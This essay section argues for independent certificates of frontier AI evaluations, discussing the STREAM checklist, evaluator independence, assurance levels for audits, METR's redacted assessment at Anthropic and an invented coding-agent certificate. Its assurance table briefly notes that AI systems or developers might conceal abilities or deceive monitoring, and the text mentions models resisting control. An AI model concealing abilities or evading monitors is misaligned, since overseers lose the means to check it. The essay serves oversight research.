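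Monitoring can catch changes that nobody declared, including new uses. It resembles the recurring local validation that some medical researchers want, except that people would check the system continuously. But some users come to harm before anyone notices a problem. If the share of bad answers doubles from 1 to 2 percent, a reviewer needs to mark about 800 randomly chosen conversations to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. At 100 conversations a day, that takes eight days. OpenAI noticed its problem faster, helped by feedback from a huge number of users, but an outside body would have neither the feedback nor the conversations unless OpenAI shared them.

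The EU's code combines all three rules, with reports every six months, updates after material changes, and monitoring after release. A certificate could do the same. It would stay valid after changes on an agreed list, but any other change would suspend it until the developer had passed the relevant tests. An urgent safety fix could take effect at once and be tested within a few days. Poor monitoring results would also suspend the certificate, and a review of how people use the system would be due on a fixed date.

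The sixth premise is false for a product name such as "GPT-4o", which covered several systems within a year. The premise can hold for a named configuration whose developer reports every change, but only while people use it for the kinds of work that the evaluators tested.

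## Reporting rules, independent assessors and what a certificate could say

An outside body needs both a rule about what the evidence must disclose and the authority to sign the certificate before it can certify a named configuration. Parts of each already exist.

### STREAM beside STARD

The nearest equivalent of STARD for frontier AI is STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues drew up in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities that someone could misuse. Some of its 28 criteria are alternatives, such as one set for human graders and another for LLM judges. The table compares STREAM's summary checklist with STARD.

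| What authors disclose | STARD 2015 | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | 3 | 1(i), the threat it is relevant to |
| Index test in detail | 10a | 3(i) to 3(iii), model version, active safeguards, elicitation |
| Reference standard | 10b, 11 | 2(ii) and 2(iii), scoring method and origin of the grading criteria |
| Cut-offs | 12a | 1(ii), results that would rule an ability in or out |
| Blinding | 13a, 13b | None, though 2(iv) and 2(v) cover who or what did the grading |
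| Number of patients or questions | 18, with the reason for it | 2(i), the number only |
| Selection of patients or questions | 6, 7, 9 | None |
| Setting and location | 8 | None |
| Unclear or missing results | 15, 16 | None |
| Variation in accuracy | 17 | 4(iii), results under other test conditions |
| Participant flow | 19 | None |
| Uncertainty | 24 | 4(ii), with the number of runs |
| Advance registration | 28 | 6(ii), in part |
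| Funding | 30 | None |

Elicitation means the prompts and other techniques that evaluators use to get the best performance out of a model.

The two lists have similar requirements for describing the test and its scoring. STREAM is weaker on what a generalisation claim depends on. None of its criteria concerns the number of sites. Criterion 4(iii) comes closest, but a developer could meet it by rerunning the same questions with one tool switched off.

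The checklist also has no item for how many runs developers excluded or why, although criterion 4(ii) covers the number they conducted. In the Singapore and Korea exercise on data leakage, changing how unfinished runs were counted could nearly double one model's score.

STARD calls for the study's registration number and the location of its protocol. STREAM's criterion 6(ii) calls for a description of the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion, and a statement of whether the developer registered it in advance. A developer could register that evidence and still choose prompts after seeing the first results.

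STREAM also has items, with no counterpart in STARD, on how well human experts do on the same questions, how long the developer's staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed about what the results meant. The item about time is useful because a developer that receives its results the day before a launch can hardly act on them.

### How developers' reports have done

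In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM to assess three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. For most benchmarks, two analysts scored each criterion separately and met to settle disagreements, and the companies could then object to the scores. All three researchers had helped write STREAM.

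Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven. None of the three reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation or concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusions.

The reports met a smaller share of the criteria for individual benchmarks than this combined score suggests. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one laboratory benchmark, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. The best-reported benchmark for Claude Opus 4 at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria, and the best-reported one for Gemini 2.5 Pro at least partly met 5 of 19.

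OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, using a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran the harder version that it recommends, in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI had named the version it used but had not explained that the choice could hide a difference, so readers could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at these problems.

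Reed and colleagues warn that three reports from one short period may not represent the industry, and their impression is that reports have become more detailed. By 2026 outsiders were also reviewing the arguments that developers built on their results. In May METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, judged that the part of an Anthropic risk report about the automation of AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. That part relied on a survey about the use of the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. A report with all these faults could still meet a checklist such as STREAM.

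NIST's draft AI 800-2 and the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science give more detail on how to run a test, and neither is limited to chemistry and biology. The network considers third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of AI. An evaluator who follows both documents will have a well-documented score, but somebody still has to decide which claims about untested cases that score supports.

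Even the form of a report is unsettled. In its account of international discussions, UK AISI lists open questions that include what information evaluators should share and how flexible a report template should be.

### Who is independent enough to sign

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice commit to having suitably qualified independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model for each systemic risk. A developer is exempt if its model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, or if it started looking for a qualified evaluator early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint one. In the second case, the developer must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

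The second exception is reasonable in a young field, but it will most often excuse developers from tests of unfamiliar risks, because few evaluators can run them. The terms "qualified" and "independent" also need clearer definitions. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on this question.

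Transluce's *Governance* page describes AEF-1, published in December 2025, as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the network of evaluators that wrote AEF-1.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 leaves large gaps. Its employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose that a competitor owns them, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. It is also lenient about family and friends, and it allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman gives a hypothetical example of a man who leaves the AI company he founded with his sister, gives her his shares and sets up an evaluation body with money from their father's charity.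 While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

A certifying body could close most of these gaps with stricter rules on disclosure and waiting periods between jobs. But Bak-Coleman also points out that evaluators may soften a finding because they want access to the next model. Disclosure does little about that, since an evaluator who only hopes to be invited back has no contract or payment to declare. The problem would shrink if someone other than the developer chose the evaluator.

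In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. Its signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control. They also say evaluators must not be owned by a frontier company, do other significant business with one, or accept any payment that depends on their findings. They want each company to take in several evaluation organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.

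Evaluators have not always worked this way. Earlier that month, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. According to a note at the top, METR worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft, Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. METR could have refused an edit, but readers cannot tell which sentences Anthropic changed.

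### Four levels of assurance

Independence helps an evaluator little if they can see only what any customer sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much an auditor saw and how much they accepted without checking. The paper's cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Length and access | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of the model through an interface, with a little internal information | Abilities that only skilled elicitation reveals; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
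| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, logs, safety documents and staff | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

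In January 2026 the proposal described only the first level as achievable. It projected the second by the middle of the year and described the others as a hope for 2027 if investment began soon.

At the first level, an auditor might conclude only that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second level, auditors repeat some of the developer's evaluations and check that the model they examined is the one customers receive. This last check bears directly on the argument's sixth premise, because without it a certifying body must take the developer's word that the tested system is the one in use.

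Even then, an audit of a company's best-known product may be a poor guide to its other products. Developers also run internal models, previews for partners and versions with different safeguards for particular customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends auditing the whole company. It also recommends that, as in financial auditing, auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

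The assurance levels measure confidence in what the company has told or shown the auditor, not how widely a result applies. An AAL-4 auditor could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a developer tested its agent honestly in one simulated office, but readers would still not know how the agent performs in another. A certificate therefore needs to give both the level of assurance and the number of sites.

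### METR inside Anthropic

Deep access made possible the fullest outside assessment so far, but some of the evidence behind it cannot be made public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained that it cannot publish all its safety information, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see that information and publish reasoned conclusions.

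METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

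METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement about redactions. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It described the aim as withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

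METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not. Readers know roughly what is missing but cannot check whether it supports the conclusion.

The public evidence leaves much more room for doubt. It centres on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, on which progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. Readers who want more certainty have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted material.

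Access still allowed METR to correct the public record. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under a factor of two and said that a higher figure than two was plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public version alone would have had little reason to suspect this.

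Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting a report at all, and suggests that Congress ask for the full version. Redactions on this scale can be avoided. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. However, that report concerned the risk of misaligned agents inside the companies, and evidence about the speed of research is probably more useful to a competitor.

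A certificate should therefore state whether its conclusion depends on evidence that readers cannot see. If it does, readers have to trust the assessor for much of what complete reporting lets them check in medicine.

### A certificate for an invented coding agent

The following certificate is for an agent that repairs reported bugs in companies' private software. The agent, the companies and the figures are invented.

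| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At a further company in the population below, the agent's repair will pass for 53 to 87 percent of reported bugs (95 percent prediction interval; the average across companies is 70 percent) |
| System configuration | Fenwick Agent, model version of 3 August 2026; scaffold 1.9; standard system prompt; default safeguards; file, terminal and testing tools; no web access; at most 45 minutes and 2 million tokens per bug |
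| Permitted local changes | Up to 1,000 words of the company's own coding rules |
| Population | The 310 companies that were using this configuration on 10 September 2026 and repair at least 150 bugs a month, mainly in Python or Java |
| Sites | The signatory drew 30 companies at random; 24 took part and 6 refused |
| Tasks | At each company, 100 bugs drawn at random from those its staff repaired in September; one attempt at each, on a copy of the earlier code |
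| Reference standard | A repair passes if it clears the company's tests and an engineer employed by the signatory would accept it; the engineer does not know whether a person or the agent wrote it |
| Unfinished runs | 96 of 2,400, counted as failures under a plan registered before testing |
| Not covered | New features, security flaws, other programming languages, use without human review, and any claim that the agent is safe |
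| Taken on trust | The developer's statement that it has not trained on these companies' code |
| Expiry | 30 April 2027; earlier if the developer changes the model, scaffold, tools or safeguards, or if fewer than 60 percent of a monthly sample of 200 repairs pass |
| Signatory | Northgate Evaluation, a non-profit, and its named lead evaluator |
| Funding and ties | $400,000 from a fund to which several developers contribute, paid before testing; nobody on the team has worked for the developer in the past two years or has an offer from it |
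| Developer's influence | The developer could correct facts and ask for the removal of security details; it asked for none |

The interval comes from the same formula as the one for the next hospital. The 24 companies' pass rates had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points. Testing only 100 bugs at each company accounts for about 4.6 points of that, which leaves real differences with a standard deviation of about 8 points. The standard error of the mean is 1.9 points, and with 24 sites the multiplier is 2.07:

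70 ± 2.07 × √(8² + 1.9²) = 70 ± 17

A salesperson would rather quote the confidence interval for the average company, which is only 66 to 74 percent.

The certificate includes several entries because a small change in method would have altered the result. If the signatory had left out the unfinished runs, the average would have risen to 73 percent. If the six companies that refused had taken part and averaged 50 percent, the average for all 30 would have been 66 percent. The certificate cannot rule out that possibility, but a reader who sees the refusals can allow for it.

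The reference standard is also open to challenge, because an engineer may recognise the agent's style and so no longer be blinded. The signatory could ask the engineers to guess who wrote each repair, and could publish how often they were right.

Parts of such a document have precedents. In its note on Mythos 5.1, METR disclosed the terms of the agreement, its main sources of evidence and its ten business days of access. Three months earlier, METR (2026) had run Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and stated that these could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) provides a precedent for saying which later models a conclusion covers, since it describes Anthropic's argument that its finding of very low risk applied to future models within a specified scope.

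### Whether certificates would be worth having

The most obvious objections are cost and delay, and delay is the greater difficulty. If OpenAI had paid for an AAL-1 audit after each of its five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, it would have spent $1.5 million to $3 million at the estimated prices. The invented certificate requires a month of collecting customers' bugs and then 800 hours of marking, at 20 minutes per repair, so the signatory probably couldn't issue it within three months of release. By then OpenAI would usually have replaced the version tested.

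Certificates therefore suit configurations that a developer promises to keep available for about a year, as business customers often want. For a consumer product that changes every few weeks, the money for certification would be better spent on monitoring.

There are also too few people to do the work. METR spent about 27 person-weeks on its assessment, which answered one question about one company. According to The Decoder, AVERI, the institute that led the work on assurance levels, had raised $7.5 million by its launch and wanted $13 million to support a staff of 14. New auditors may also lack good methods to learn. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) found that few existing resources for evaluating AI come with evidence that they are usable or effective in practice.

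Dividing the work would ease the shortage of assessors for ordinary claims about ability, but probably not for assessments like METR's. The engineers who grade the hypothetical agent's repairs, for example, need to understand software but not frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes subcontracting of this kind, with accreditation for auditors and another body to oversee them.

An assessor paid by the developer has a reason to please it. METR avoids fees from the companies it assesses but accepts access and free use of their models, which it needs for its work. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for developers to pay into a common assessment fund, on the grounds that philanthropy is too unpredictable and small. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, would start the fund, so the fund would need rules to stop those developers from choosing their own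 assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* instead calls for a separate body to handle accreditation and funding. This looks better suited to the problem of assessors depending on developers for future access, provided that the clearinghouse also assigns the assessors.

Publishing a full account of a test for biological weapons could teach someone how to make the weapons. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave out such details, show them to an independent party such as a government institute, and print that party's statement in the report. The Canadian AI safety institute takes a similar view. UK AISI summarises its position as maximum transparency, with selective disclosure for matters such as hazardous datasets and methods of defeating safeguards. This compromise is fair when a reviewer can confirm specific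 facts, such as that 200 questions covered the stated topics. It is less satisfactory when readers have to accept the reviewer's overall judgement, as METR's readers did.

Even an accurate certificate may mislead people who never read it. The "not covered" line in the invented example excludes safety, but an advertisement would probably say only "independently certified". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Companies will also have a financial reason to want a certificate. Fortune (2026) reported in January that a listed AI company without outside auditors could face shareholder lawsuits if a failure lowered its share price, and Anthropic has since gone public. A certifying body could require anyone who mentions its certificate to quote the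 claim and the exclusions in full, and withdraw the certificate if they do not.

Developers argue for more flexibility than a standard certificate allows. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports third-party assessments where appropriate and fit for purpose, as a supplement to internal assessments of a model's abilities and safeguards. This position suits companies that would rather decide for themselves when to invite outsiders, but some people who want more scrutiny also support it.

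Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing auditing before the science can support it. Companies do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring that risk. A fixed procedure could also become obsolete within months. For example, an assessor required to keep using METR's 38 tasks would have learned less and less from testing each new model.

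The case for flexibility is therefore strong for claims about danger but weak for claims about routine work. For routine work, the signatory in the example can use existing methods to define the population, sample the companies and grade the repairs. An assessor looking for signs that a model might resist control needs freedom to follow up whatever looks odd. The assessor can still meet strict reporting rules by publishing a plan beforehand and then listing every departure from it.
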